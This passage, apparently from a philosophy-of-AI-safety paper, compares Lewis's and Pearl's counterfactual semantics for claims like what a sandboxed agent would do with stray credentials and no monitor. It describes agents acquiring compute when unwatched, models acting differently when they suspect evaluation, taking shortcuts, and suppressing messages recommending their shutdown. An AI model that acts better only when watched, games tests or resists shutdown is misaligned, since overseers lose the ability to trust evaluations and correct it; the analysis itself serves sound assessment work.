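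Fixing the ranking before anyone works out the verdict would limit this, as would checking whether the ranking can distinguish an agent with D = 1 from an agent with D = 0. Lewis's ranking can in the original sandbox, because stray credentials lead to R = 1 for the first agent and R = 0 for the second. Counting changed facts gives R = 0 for both, as does treating the operator's rule as unbreakable. Treating the rule as unbreakable may still answer a sensible question about the sandbox in normal operation, but a developer shouldn't present the answer as a finding about the agent's inclinations.

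### Is similarity too vague?

New York and San Francisco may be similar in cost of living but not in topography. If closeness between worlds is this flexible, a critic may doubt that it can settle whether anything is true. Lewis replied that counterfactuals are also vague and dependent on context, so an analysis of them should be too. Stalnaker compares the selection function to the range of things that "all" covers in a sentence. That range changes with the conversation although the word keeps one meaning, and people usually understand each other without stating the range.

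This defense works better for ordinary talk than for safety reports, because a developer and a regulator may not share a context. But they could adapt Stalnaker's treatment of ties and count the claim as true only if it is true on every ranking that both accept. If they disagree about whether the operator's rule can break, the sandbox claim has no settled truth value until they resolve the disagreement.

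Other critics object to how Lewis arrived at his weights. He looked at which counterfactuals seem true and chose weights that would make them true. G. Lee Bowie argued in 1979 that the weights then can't explain why those counterfactuals are true, or can explain it only circularly. The problem is worse for AI systems, because people have no shared intuitions about the disputed counterfactuals. An assessor would have to justify the ranking by its results in less disputed cases, such as what a monitor would do if someone changed its settings.

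Michael Morreau's more formal objection, from 2010, adapts Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting method can turn individual preferences into a coherent collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. Morreau argues that respects of similarity can't be combined into an overall ranking either. But one of Arrow's conditions is that no single voter always prevails. A strict order of priority avoids this result by giving up that condition, because the first criterion determines how two worlds rank whenever they differ on it. The problem could still arise within a criterion, since "big, widespread and varied" combines several respects of similarity.

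Lucas Champollion, Ivano Ciardelli and Linmin Zhang (2016) describe a case that challenges any ranking of worlds by closeness. A light is on when two switches are both up or both down, and both are now up. If switch A were down, the light would be off, and the same goes for switch B. For these claims to be true, the closest worlds where one switch is down must leave the other up. The closest worlds where the switches are *not both up* therefore have just one switch down, and the similarity theory implies that the light would be off in that case too. That seems wrong, since both switches might be down. A claim about what an agent would do "if its safeguards weren't all in place" carries the same risk, because the closest worlds may be missing only one safeguard. An assessor who wants the claim to cover the loss of several safeguards should say so in the antecedent.

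### Elga's egg

Lewis wanted his ranking to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round. Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, gives the example of a glass that would hit the ground later if I dropped it now. Claims that a change now would mean a change in the past are usually false. Lewis didn't build this direction into the ranking, because he didn't want to rule out backward causation by definition. He thought it followed from the fact that a small miracle can make history diverge from ours, but only an enormous one could make it match ours again, because every event leaves many traces.

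In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues that this difference often doesn't exist. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan. By 8:05 the egg has cooked, Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbor may have filmed it. On Lewis's view, a world where she never cracked the egg could match ours from 8:05 on only if a huge miracle produced all these traces.

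Elga runs the laws backward from 8:05. The egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and the air converge to throw it back into its shell. This requires extremely precise coordination between molecules. If a few molecules in the pan are slightly out of place, they knock their neighbors off course, the disturbance spreads, and the vibrations never converge. The egg stays in the pan, where it cools and eventually rots as the backward run continues.

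So a small miracle at 8:05 is enough to give a world where Gretta never cracked the egg but everything afterward matches our history exactly. That world has a bizarre past, in which the egg starts as rotten slime in the pan and gradually becomes fresh, and similar coincidences produce Gretta's memory and the neighbor's video. But it contains only one small violation of law and matches our entire future after 8:05, so Lewis's ranking gives no reason to place it further away than a world that matches our past.

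If the argument carries over to the sandbox, there is a world where the agent had credentials last night but everything from this morning on matches the actual world exactly, including logs that show no credentials. In a world with such a strange past, the agent's behavior needn't follow from its training. Lewis's criteria then no longer guarantee R = 1, though they don't guarantee R = 0 either.

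*Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* defends Lewis by adding a criterion to the ranking. A criterion that penalized violations of the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in an isolated system almost never decreases, would put the world with the un-rotting egg very far away. Barry Loewer instead developed a new analysis of counterfactuals from David Albert's work on statistical mechanics, as Heitmann (2024) describes in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*.

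A simpler solution is for the assessor to stipulate that exact match counts only up to the moment the credentials appear. Matching the actual future then doesn't make a world closer, so the stray-credentials world is again the closest. Lewis left the direction of time out of his ranking for philosophical reasons that don't apply when assessing an agent that rents servers.

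## Where the two rules agree and where they differ

Pearl's rule and Lewis's ranking give the same verdicts in both versions of the sandbox, but their general relationship is more complicated. If they always agreed, an assessor could use whichever was easier. For about a decade, many people thought something close to full agreement had been proved. Baltag (2023) still wrote in *The dynamic logic of causality* that the relationship "has remained murky".

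### The claim of 1998

David Galles and Pearl compared the two rules by asking which general principles about counterfactuals hold under each. Three of these principles matter most here. As before, Y_x is the value of Y after an intervention that sets X to x, and Y_xw is its value if the intervention also sets W to w.

- *Effectiveness:* X_xw = x. A variable has whatever value the intervention gives it.
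- *Composition:* if W_x = w and Y_x = y, then Y_xw = y. Setting W to the value it would have had anyway makes no difference.
- *Reversibility:* if Y_xw = y and W_xy = w, then Y_x = y, where Y and W are different variables. If W = w would bring about Y = y, and Y = y would bring about W = w, then x alone is enough for both.

Lewis's theory guarantees effectiveness and composition, but not reversibility. Effectiveness holds because the closest worlds with credentials contain credentials. Composition holds because, if the monitor is off in all of those worlds, they are also the closest worlds with credentials and the monitor off. Halpern (2013), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, gives an abstract counterexample to reversibility, which would fit two agents that share an account. In the actual world, they have no credentials and neither rents servers. The closest other world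 adds only credentials. In the next closest, the agents have credentials and both rent. Reversibility fails because, given credentials, each agent would rent if the other did, but credentials alone would lead neither to rent, since neither would rent first. If each agent's equation just copied the other agent's choice, the equations would have two solutions, and reversibility applies only to causal models that always have exactly one solution.

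Galles and Pearl concluded that for *acyclic* models, meaning those without causal loops, "the causal model framework does not add any restrictions to counterfactuals" beyond Lewis's. Halpern points out that their own results imply that it does, because acyclic models obey reversibility, which Lewis's rankings need not satisfy. Galles and Pearl had also argued that causal models satisfy all of Lewis's relevant axioms, which would support the converse claim that Lewis's framework adds no restrictions to the causal one. Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant to restrict both frameworks to the acyclic case, but nobody had defined what it would mean for a ranking of worlds to be acyclic.

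### Turning equations into a ranking

Halpern defines a ranking as acyclic, or *recursive*, if the variables can be ordered so that changing a later one never affects an earlier one. More exactly, if W comes before Y, then W has the same value in the closest world where X = x as in the closest world where X = x and Y = y. The definition also rules out ties, as Stalnaker did, and requires a world for every combination of values. Halpern proves that every acyclic causal model has a recursive ranking that makes the same counterfactuals true, and vice versa, provided the antecedent sets endogenous variables to particular values.

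Halpern gets from equations to a ranking by treating every combination of values as a world and defining the closest world where K = 1 as the one Pearl's rule produces. For the actual sandbox run, that is the stray-credentials world. The infrastructure-task world is not a candidate because T has a different value there.

In the other direction, Halpern builds the equations one variable at a time, using the closest worlds to a chosen starting world. With the actual sandbox run as the starting world, the equations are K := 0, M := 0, and R := K and not M. T and D don't appear because the equations only have to reproduce the counterfactuals that are true in that run. A small change to the construction lets each world have its own setting of the exogenous variables.

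So Galles and Pearl's claim is correct in the acyclic case if the restriction applies to both sides. But the theorem guarantees only that *some* ranking agrees with the equations, and it derives that ranking from the equations themselves. An assessor therefore can't assume that a ranking chosen on other grounds will agree. In the sandbox, Lewis's criteria happen to agree with Pearl's rule, but the ranking that treats the operator's rule as unbreakable doesn't.

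Halpern and Pass (2025) have terms for this gap in *Causality Without Causal Models*. A ranking *corresponds* to a causal model if, whenever an antecedent fixes every variable but one, in the closest worlds the remaining variable has the value its equation gives it. The ranking *strongly corresponds* if, in addition, there is a world for every combination of values, and the exogenous variables keep their values in the closest worlds unless the antecedent rules those values out.

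Strong correspondence guarantees the same verdicts as Pearl's rule, within the limits of Halpern's theorem, but plain correspondence doesn't. A ranking can correspond to the sandbox model and still make the infrastructure-task world the closest world where K = 1, since "K = 1" leaves several variables open. Such a ranking doesn't strongly correspond, because T changes from 0 to 1 in that world, which makes the counterfactual a *backtracking* one. When two assessors disagree about the sandbox, they should therefore check whether both are holding T and D fixed.

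### A love triangle

The agreement does not extend to all models with causal loops, even when the equations have exactly one solution after every intervention. Galles and Pearl's argument, applied unchanged to these models, would imply that it does, but Halpern gives a counterexample with three equations. Santorio (2014) tells a story that fits these equations in *Filtering semantics for counterfactuals*.

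Andy, Billy and Charlie have all stayed away from a party. Billy is pursuing Andy, Charlie is pursuing Billy, and Andy is pursuing Charlie. Each of them would go if the person they are pursuing were there and their own pursuer weren't:

- A := C and not B
- B := A and not C
- C := B and not A

The only solution is that nobody goes. If we set A to 1, Charlie stays at home to avoid Andy, so Billy goes. By the same reasoning, if Billy were at the party, Charlie would be too, but Andy wouldn't, and if Charlie were there, Andy would be too, but Billy wouldn't.

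No ranking of worlds makes all of this true. Suppose Andy is at the party in the closest world where at least one of the three is there. This must also be the closest world where Andy is there, so Billy is there too. That makes it the closest world where Billy is there, so Charlie is there as well. But Charlie was supposed to stay away if Andy went. Starting with Billy or Charlie leads to a similar contradiction, and allowing ties doesn't help.

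Each framework therefore allows a case that the other rules out. Lewis's rankings allow the case in which two agents would each follow the other but neither starts, and causal models with unique solutions allow the love triangle.

Galles and Pearl missed this because they set aside one of Lewis's axioms. They considered it irrelevant because its antecedents contain "or", while an intervention sets a variable to one definite value. In the version of the logic that Halpern uses, the crucial axiom is that if a result would follow from one condition and would also follow from another, it would follow from "one or the other". None of the counterfactuals about the party contains "or", but the proof that they conflict depends on what would happen if at least one of the three were there. With the axiom, one can derive that if any of them were at the party, none of them would be. Halpern shows that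 the other axioms alone can't establish the conflict.

It isn't obvious how much this matters in practice. Halpern thinks such models represent causality poorly and knows of no interesting real situation that needs one. Santorio thinks the party is such a situation, and that ordinary speakers would accept the counterfactuals about it.

I find Halpern's suggestion to add time more persuasive for this case. "If Andy were there at eight, Billy would be there by nine" and "if Billy were there at eight, Charlie would be there by nine" don't combine into a contradiction, because the second requires Billy to be there at eight and the first only has him there by nine.

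### What to give up when the antecedent contradicts the facts

Santorio traces the disagreement to how each theory handles inconsistent information. Suppose an assessor lists what is known about the sandbox: T = 0, D = 1 and the three equations. Adding K = 1 contradicts T = 0 and K := T taken together. *Premise semantics*, a relative of Lewis's theory, considers every way of keeping as much of the list as possible. Here there are two:

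- Give up K := T. This leads to the stray-credentials world, where R = 1.
- Give up T = 0. This leads to the infrastructure-task world, where R = 0.

Since the two conflict, neither "the agent would acquire computing power" nor "the agent would not" is true, unless ranking some premises above others resolves the conflict.

Santorio instead proposes removing premises selectively, a procedure called *filtering*. Each premise is paired with the question it answers. K := T answers whether the agent has credentials. The antecedent answers the same question, so it replaces K := T, and all other premises stay. The result is R = 1, as under Pearl's rule.

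A suitable ranking of worlds can reproduce this result in the sandbox case but not in the party case, because Lewis's ranking depends only on the starting world. Filtering removes Andy's equation when the antecedent is about Andy and Billy's when it is about Billy, so in effect each antecedent has its own ranking.

Lorini (2023), in *A Rule-Based Modal View of Causal Reasoning*, reconciles the two rules for variables with only two values. If the equations have a solution after the intervention, Pearl's counterfactual is equivalent to a Lewis counterfactual about the equations themselves. The antecedent "if Andy were at the party" becomes "if the rule for Andy were that Andy is there regardless". This also removes the contradiction in the love triangle, since Billy can be at the party without any such rule for Billy. The drawback is that a regulator might not realize the antecedent has changed.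 In the sandbox, "if the agent had credentials" would mean "if the sandbox had a different rule for issuing credentials".

### One condition inside another

In *Interventionist counterfactuals*, Briggs (2012) extends Pearl's rule to counterfactuals that contain other counterfactuals. Briggs finds that *modus ponens*, the inference from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", fails for these nested counterfactuals.

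In Briggs's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* retells, a captain orders a loyal and accurate soldier to shoot a prisoner. The soldier shoots and the prisoner dies. Consider this argument:

1. If the soldier had shot, then even if the captain hadn't given the order, the prisoner would have died.
2. The soldier did shoot.
3. So if the captain hadn't given the order, the prisoner would have died.

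The premises seem true, but the conclusion seems false because a loyal soldier wouldn't have shot without an order. Pearl's rule gives the same verdicts. The outer "if" replaces the soldier's equation, "shoot if ordered", with "shoot". This changes no facts, because the soldier shot anyway, but it cuts the link to the captain. The prisoner would then have died even without the order. In the conclusion the link is intact, so without the order the prisoner would have lived. On Lewis's theory the first premise is false. The soldier did shoot, so the closest world where the soldier shot is the actual one, and there the prisoner would have lived without the order.

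The same thing can happen in a safety argument. In the sandbox where M := K, the monitor comes on when the agent has credentials. On Pearl's rule, it is true that if the monitor were off, then if the agent had credentials, it would acquire computing power. The monitor is in fact off, but it doesn't follow that the agent would acquire computing power if it had credentials, because the credentials would switch the monitor on.

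According to the principle called *import–export*, the nested sentence is equivalent to "if the monitor were off *and* the agent had credentials, it would acquire computing power". Allan Gibbard proved in 1981 that, given classical logic and one further assumption, a conditional that obeys both import–export and modus ponens is just the material conditional.

The boxed agent from earlier illustrates the proof. Let H be the material conditional "if the agent is able to acquire resources, it does not acquire them", which is true because the agent is never able to. H and "the agent is able" together entail that it doesn't acquire resources, so if H were true and the agent were able, it would not acquire them. By import–export, if H were true, then if the agent were able, it would not acquire resources. Since H is true, it follows by modus ponens that the agent would not acquire resources if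 it were able, and every agent in a locked box would again count as restrained.

A theory of counterfactuals therefore has to give up at least one of the two principles. Briggs's extension of Pearl's rule gives up modus ponens for nested counterfactuals, while Lewis gives up import–export. In *Causal Effects and Counterfactual Conditionals*, Markus suggests that the choice depends on whether one thinks of an antecedent as an intervention that can be undone. If it can't be undone, it makes sense for the soldier's link to the captain to stay cut, and the theory has to give up modus ponens. If it can, the theory should give up import–export instead.

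Some philosophers dispute that Briggs's example separates Pearl's rule from closest worlds. Stern (2021), in *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds*, revises a semantics by Vann McGee in which each "if" adds a hypothesis to a list, and the final consequent must hold in the nearest world where everything on the list is true. This gives the same verdict on the soldier as the causal model, while every world still counts as among the nearest to itself. The revised semantics keeps the idea of nearness, though modus ponens still fails for nested counterfactuals. Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, also answers Briggs's example, and uses other cases to argue that a semantics based strictly on interventions is too limited.

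An assessor can avoid this debate by putting both conditions into one antecedent. The antecedent "if the agent had credentials and the monitor were off" gives R = 1 under both Pearl's rule and Lewis's ranking.

### Matching verdicts with different meanings

Markus argues that the formal systems must match for the two theories to be equivalent, but that a match is not enough, because their symbols may mean different things. Lewis wanted to define causation in terms of counterfactuals, so to avoid circularity his laws had to be true generalizations with no causal content. Pearl instead starts with equations that are causal. Two assessors could therefore agree that R would be 1 but disagree about what they had to know to reach that conclusion.

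Markus also finds differences between the formal systems themselves. Pearl's axioms imply conditional excluded middle, which Stalnaker accepts and Lewis rejects.

The two theories also differ in which sentences they can handle. Markus's example is "If one stock plunges, they all will." An AI equivalent might be "If one copy of the agent rented servers, they all would." Lewis's theory can evaluate this sentence without changes. Pearl's standard equations apply to one case at a time, so the modeler has to decide whether one copy's value may depend on another's.

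Claims about possibility are also harder to handle with Pearl's rule. A variable for whether an agent *can* acquire resources has the same defect as the earlier variable for "able", because no intervention can sensibly set it independently of whether the agent does acquire them. Lewis's theory avoids the problem by treating "can" as a claim about which worlds are accessible.

### Agents that react to their environment

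An AI agent can be part of a causal loop because it acts on its environment, observes the result and acts again. Suppose the monitor now comes on when the agent acquires computing power, so M := R, while the agent still acquires it only when unwatched. After an intervention that gives this agent credentials, the equations reduce to R := not M and M := R. These have no solution, because if R is 1, the monitor is on and R should be 0, and if R is 0, the monitor is off and R should be 1.

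In Halpern's semantics for models with loops, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in *every* solution. If the equations have no solution, it is automatically true both that the agent would acquire computing power and that it wouldn't. A developer could then report the safety claim as true without learning anything about the agent. Loops that produce several solutions are less of a problem, because the solutions can act like several worlds tied for closest, which Lewis allows. Halpern suspects that most models with loops that arise in practice will fit Lewis's framework.

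The usual remedy is to *unroll* the model, giving each variable a separate copy for each time step. Suppose the monitor responds one step after the agent acts, so M at step t+1 equals R at step t, and the agent responds to the monitor at once. If the monitor starts off and the agent has credentials throughout, the agent would acquire computing power at the first step, stop when the monitor came on, and start again when it went off, so R would run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The unrolled model is acyclic, so Halpern's theorem applies to it, but the claim now has to specify when the agent would refrain. The steps also have to be short enough that the agent and the monitor can't both respond to each other within one step, since that would make the model cyclic again.

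Closest-world semantics can also represent time. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) applies Lewis's rule to multi-agent systems by ranking *traces*, which are sequences of states over a whole run. A counterfactual is true of a trace if its consequent holds in the closest accessible traces where its antecedent holds.

The choice of rule depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | Suitable rule | What the assessor has to do |
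|---|---|---|---|
| Changing particular variables in a past run | "If this agent had had credentials, it would have rented servers." | Either, if the model is acyclic | Use a ranking that strongly corresponds to the model |
| A condition that arises in the usual way | "If the agent had credentials in normal operation, a monitor would be watching." | Closest worlds | Say which earlier facts may change |
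| One condition inside another | "If the monitor were off, then if the agent had credentials, it would rent servers." | Either, after rewriting | Join the two conditions with "and" |
| Several copies at once | "If one copy rented servers, they all would." | Closest worlds | Extend the equations before using Pearl's rule |
| What would be possible | "If it lost its credentials, it would still be able to rent servers." | Closest worlds | Say which worlds count as possible |
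| Agent and environment reacting to each other | "If it had credentials, it would rent servers despite the monitor." | Pearl's rule | Unroll the model and give the claim a time |

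## Saying what "if able to" changes

Pearl's rule needs an antecedent that specifies which variables change, and "the agent is able to acquire resources" leaves this open. Lewis's theory can evaluate the phrase as it stands, by looking at the closest worlds where the agent is able in any way at all. But the ranking then determines which way counts, and the speaker may have had another in mind. An agent could become able to rent servers in several ways:

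- Someone issues it credentials.
- Its sandbox gains a network connection.
- It becomes skilled enough to get past a cloud provider's login checks.
- A monitor that would have stopped it goes offline.
- It finds out about an opportunity it already had.

The sandbox model covers only credentials and monitoring, but changing how these are set can make the same claim true or false. In the actual run, where D = 1, do(K=1, M=0) gives R = 1 and do(K=1, M=1) gives R = 0. The claim that the agent would not acquire resources if able to is therefore false if "able" means having credentials with nobody watching, and true if it means having credentials while a monitor watches. Under Pearl's rule, the claim has no truth value until the speaker chooses one of these meanings.

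An assessor who writes only "if the agent had credentials", without mentioning the monitor, is relying on the causal model to predict correctly whether the monitor comes on.

The monitor in the sandbox only watches, so a monitored agent is still able to order servers but holds back. If the monitor blocked every order, the agent wouldn't be able to acquire anything, and we could infer no more about its inclinations from R = 0 than we could in the locked box.

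### Every way or some way

Some antecedents deliberately cover several cases. A regulator may want to know what an agent would do "if it had credentials, with or without a monitor", or "if its safeguards weren't all in place". Pearl's rule can't evaluate these as written, because it requires a single value for each variable it changes.

Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, illustrate the gap with a firing squad. A captain gives the signal, two soldiers fire, and the prisoner dies. They ask whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier or the other hadn't fired. Stopping either soldier alone makes no difference, but stopping both saves the prisoner. All three interventions make "one soldier or the other hadn't fired" true, and the standard rule doesn't determine which to use.

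Negation causes the same problem when a variable has more than two values. Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* quotes Einstein's remark that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician. An intervention has to give Einstein some other profession, and "not a physicist" doesn't specify one. Likewise, "if the agent's access weren't read-only" could mean full access or no access.

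In *Interventionist counterfactuals*, Briggs proposes that "if A or B, then C" is true only if C holds after an intervention that brings about A, after one that brings about B, and after one that brings about both. In the firing squad case, "if either soldier had not fired, the prisoner would have lived" is therefore false, because the prisoner would still have died if only one soldier had held fire. In the sandbox, whether an agent with credentials acquires computing power depends on whether there is a monitor. If the agent is described as having credentials "with or without a monitor", then "it would acquire computing power" and "it would not" are both false.

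This is a cautious rule for safety claims, since a single bad case is enough to refute the claim. But Halpern and Pass see no clear justification for the rule and note that it validates a controversial principle called *simplification of disjunctive antecedents*. The principle lets us infer both "if A, then C" and "if B, then C" from "if A or B, then C".

The sandbox with M := K shows why this is controversial. There, the agent would refrain if it had credentials. "It has credentials" is logically equivalent to "it has credentials, or it has credentials and the monitor is off". If we use the longer version as the antecedent and simplify, we get the false claim that the agent would refrain if it had credentials and the monitor were off. Briggs blocks the argument by denying that logically equivalent antecedents are always interchangeable. The drawback is that an assessor can change a verdict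 by rewording an antecedent, even when both wordings are true in exactly the same situations.

Halpern and Pass use the opposite rule, under which a counterfactual is true if *some* way of setting the variables in its antecedent makes both the antecedent and the consequent true. They call the rule somewhat ad hoc and give an example of its odd results. Let X and Y each take the values 0, 1 or 2, with Y := X, and suppose that X is actually 0. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1, and setting X to 2 makes Y equal 2. So "if X were not 0, Y would be 1" and "if X were not 0, Y would be 2" are both true, a result that no ranking of worlds could give.

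Halpern and Pass chose the rule because it lets their general definition of causation agree with an established one. But it would be a bad rule for safety reports. For an agent given credentials "with or without a monitor", the rule makes both "the agent would refrain" and "the agent would acquire computing power" true, so a developer could publish only the first.

### How people read these antecedents

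The dispute is partly about what ordinary sentences mean, which researchers can test. *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals* (Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion, 2018) reports an experiment using the two switches from the earlier objection to Lewis. Both switches are up, and the light is on only if they match. Participants recruited online saw a wiring diagram and judged one of five sentences true, false or indeterminate, along with a control sentence that had an obvious answer. The researchers collected responses from 2,299 native speakers of American English and rejected 38% of them, mostly because of wrong answers to the control, which left 1,425.

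| Sentence | Responses | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If switch A was down, the light would be off. | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| If switch B was down, the light would be off. | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| If switch A or switch B was down, the light would be off. | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be off. | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
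| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be on. | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

"A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" are true in the same situations. A separate test confirmed that most people treat them this way. With both switches down, 81% judged the first true and 91% the second. Inside a counterfactual, however, 69% agreed with the first wording and only 22% with the second. When the researchers changed the wiring so that the light was on only with both switches up, 85% accepted the "not both up" sentence, so the longer wording wasn't simply too hard to follow.

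Ciardelli and colleagues infer that people who read "or" tend to consider moving only one switch at a time, while people who read "not both up" also consider moving both. Briggs's rule makes both sentences false, because the light stays on if both switches are down. The rule therefore fits the responses to "not both up" but not those to "or".

In *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg repeated the main result with twins, Arthur and Bill, who are trying to balance a see-saw. They found that negation matters even without "and" or "or". More people accepted "If Arthur was on the right, the see-saw would be balanced" than the same sentence with "not on the left", even though left and right are the only two positions. Participants also picked pictures of what things would look like if the antecedent were true. After reading "on the right", 11% included a picture with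 both boys on the right, compared with about half after "not on the left" and about three-quarters after "not both on the left".

Ciardelli and colleagues take their results as evidence against any theory based on minimal change. Romoli and colleagues think such a theory can still be right if negation brings extra alternatives to mind. Schwarz suspects that the context shifts, because it sounds odd to assert the "or" sentence and deny the "not both" sentence together.

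Readers may imagine different failures when they read "if the agent were unconfined or unmonitored" and "if the agent weren't both confined and monitored," even though the two phrases look interchangeable. It is safer for an assessor to list the combinations: unconfined but monitored, confined but unmonitored, and neither confined nor monitored.

### Averaging over the ways

Rosella and Sprenger use a weighted average instead of choosing between "every" and "some". They find the probability of the consequent after each intervention that would make the antecedent true, and give more weight to interventions that disturb the model less. They measure disturbance by counting how many counterfactual dependencies between variables an intervention breaks, out of all the possible ones.

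In a version of the firing squad where signals and rifles sometimes fail, they suppose we know only that the prisoner died. The probability that the prisoner would have lived is 0.598 if one particular soldier hadn't fired and 0.9 if neither had. There are 12 possible dependencies among the four variables. Stopping one soldier breaks one of them, the soldier's dependence on the captain. Stopping both breaks three, because the prisoner's fate no longer depends on the captain either. The distances from the original model are 1/12, 1/12 and 3/12. Weights in inverse proportion to these distances are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, so the answer is

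3/7 × 0.598 + 3/7 × 0.598 + 1/7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.64.

The result has to lie between the lowest and highest probabilities used to calculate it. Rosella and Sprenger call this the *Convexity Principle* and argue that *imaging*, a probabilistic method based on closest worlds, can violate it. Imaging moves the probability of each world where the antecedent is false to the closest worlds where the antecedent is true. The version they examine gives 0.56 or 0.57 here, depending on which worlds count as closest. That would make the prisoner less likely to survive if *at least* one soldier had held fire than if one particular soldier had.

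Their method gives a less useful answer for the sandbox because it ignores how common unmonitored credentials are. The interventions do(K=1, M=0) and do(K=1, M=1) replace the same two equations, so they get equal weight, and the probability of acquisition is 0.5. An assessor could instead stipulate a weight of 0.2 for the unmonitored case, which would make the probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

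Lassiter had earlier proposed justifying such a number by weighting each intervention according to how probable the resulting situation is under the causal model. Suppose 4% of runs are infrastructure tasks with credentials and a monitor, and another 1% are routine tasks with no monitor in which a faulty script issues credentials. The unmonitored case then gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

Lassiter was criticizing a theory that Ciardelli and colleagues based on their experiment. The theory requires the consequent to hold in every case that a negated antecedent leaves open. At a stadium concert with 90,000 fans, it seems true that the stadium would still be crowded if the full 90,000 hadn't come. But the theory makes this false, because one way for the full 90,000 not to come is for nobody to come. The same example counts against Briggs's rule. Lassiter gives the empty stadium negligible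 weight, because tens of thousands of people would have to stay home independently.

In the firing squad, if each rifle fails 10% of the time and the captain almost always gives the signal, the probability that the prisoner would still have died if the soldiers had not both fired is about 90%. With the two switches, there is no reason to think any combination is more likely than another, so the three combinations in which the switches are not both up get equal weight, and the probability that the light would be off is 2/3. Lassiter suggests that this middling value may explain why so many people answered "indeterminate".

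These weights suit everyday conversation but have a drawback in a safety report, because the figure of 0.2 depends on how often the operator's script fails. If the operator fixes most of the script's faults, the figure falls toward zero, even though the agent is as ready to acquire computing power as before. The weighted figure may be what someone estimating the risk of next month's deployment wants, but someone asking about the agent's inclinations needs the separate results, 1 without a monitor and 0 with one. Reporting them separately also gives an upper limit, because by the Convexity Principle no choice of weights can push the average above the worst case.

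### When "able" means more capable

An operator can issue credentials without changing the agent, but increasing the agent's skill is harder. An assessor could add a variable S for skill to the sandbox model and set it to 1 while holding D fixed, but making the actual agent more skilled may take further training, which also sets D. That training would produce a different set of weights, and it is unclear whether a claim about "the system" would still apply to them.

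Two versions of a model can respond very differently to the same change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two versions of Anthropic's model Fable in an environment with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. Adding a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior lowered the rate only to 53% for Fable 5.1, but to 7% for Fable 5.2. Predicting Fable 5.2's response to that line from Fable 5.1's would therefore have given a badly wrong answer. The comparison covers just one environment, however, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

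*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 23 language models for *unsanctioned behavior*, meaning actions that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the AI down. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and those of the humans, though individual models varied a lot. The study found no clear trend in how much strategic considerations in general explained the models' behavior. It also compared separately trained models, so it can't show what one agent would do if it alone became more skilled.

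An assessor can make the antecedent more definite in three ways, each of which changes what the claim is about:

- **Same weights, more help.** The agent gets a tool or an expert assistant that supplies the missing skill. The stand-in tools in *PropensityBench* work like this. A trial is possible, but it covers only the skill that the tool provides.
- **Same training methods, more training.** The claim is now about what a developer's methods produce. Anthropic's claim about models it will train in the near future is of this kind, and it needs evidence from more than one model.
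- **Same inclinations, more skill.** The assessor stipulates that D stays fixed. Lewis's semantics can evaluate this, and so can Pearl's if skill and inclination have separate equations. But there may be no way to build such a system and test it.

The third version is probably closest to what people mean by "it would never do that, even if it could". It is also the hardest to support with evidence.

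### When an opportunity looks like a test

An assessor may plant credentials to see what an agent would do with them. But if the agent suspects a test, planting them changes its beliefs as well as its access.

To put this in the sandbox, let Q = 1 if an assessor planted the credentials and B = 1 if the agent believes it is in a test. Suppose the agent refrains whenever it believes this, so that R := K and not M and D and not B. The result of a trial then depends on what causes the belief:

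- If B := Q, only planted credentials make the agent suspicious. It refrains in the trial (R = 0) but would use real credentials that reached it by accident (R = 1).
- If B := K, any credentials make it suspicious. It refrains in both cases, so the trial gives the right answer.

The equation B := K is plausible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many dangerous opportunities arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in deployment, so a model could reasonably suspect an evaluation. But restraint based on that suspicion may not last, because credentials will stop being a sign of a test if developers begin to give agents such tasks routinely.

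Recognizing a test is called *evaluation awareness*, and it has become common enough to affect assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often internal readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the rate as 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for another model because the model too often mentioned being in a test.

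Models don't always behave better when they may be in a test. Fable 5.2 did when it suspected one after peralice's extra line, but Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. The correct objective and an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially in opposite directions.

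This may partly explain peralice's result, since the added line mentions both that the benchmark is a benchmark and what it measures. Other evidence also suggests that awareness alone may have little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. The variable B may therefore be too coarse, because it records whether the agent suspects a test but not what it thinks the test measures.

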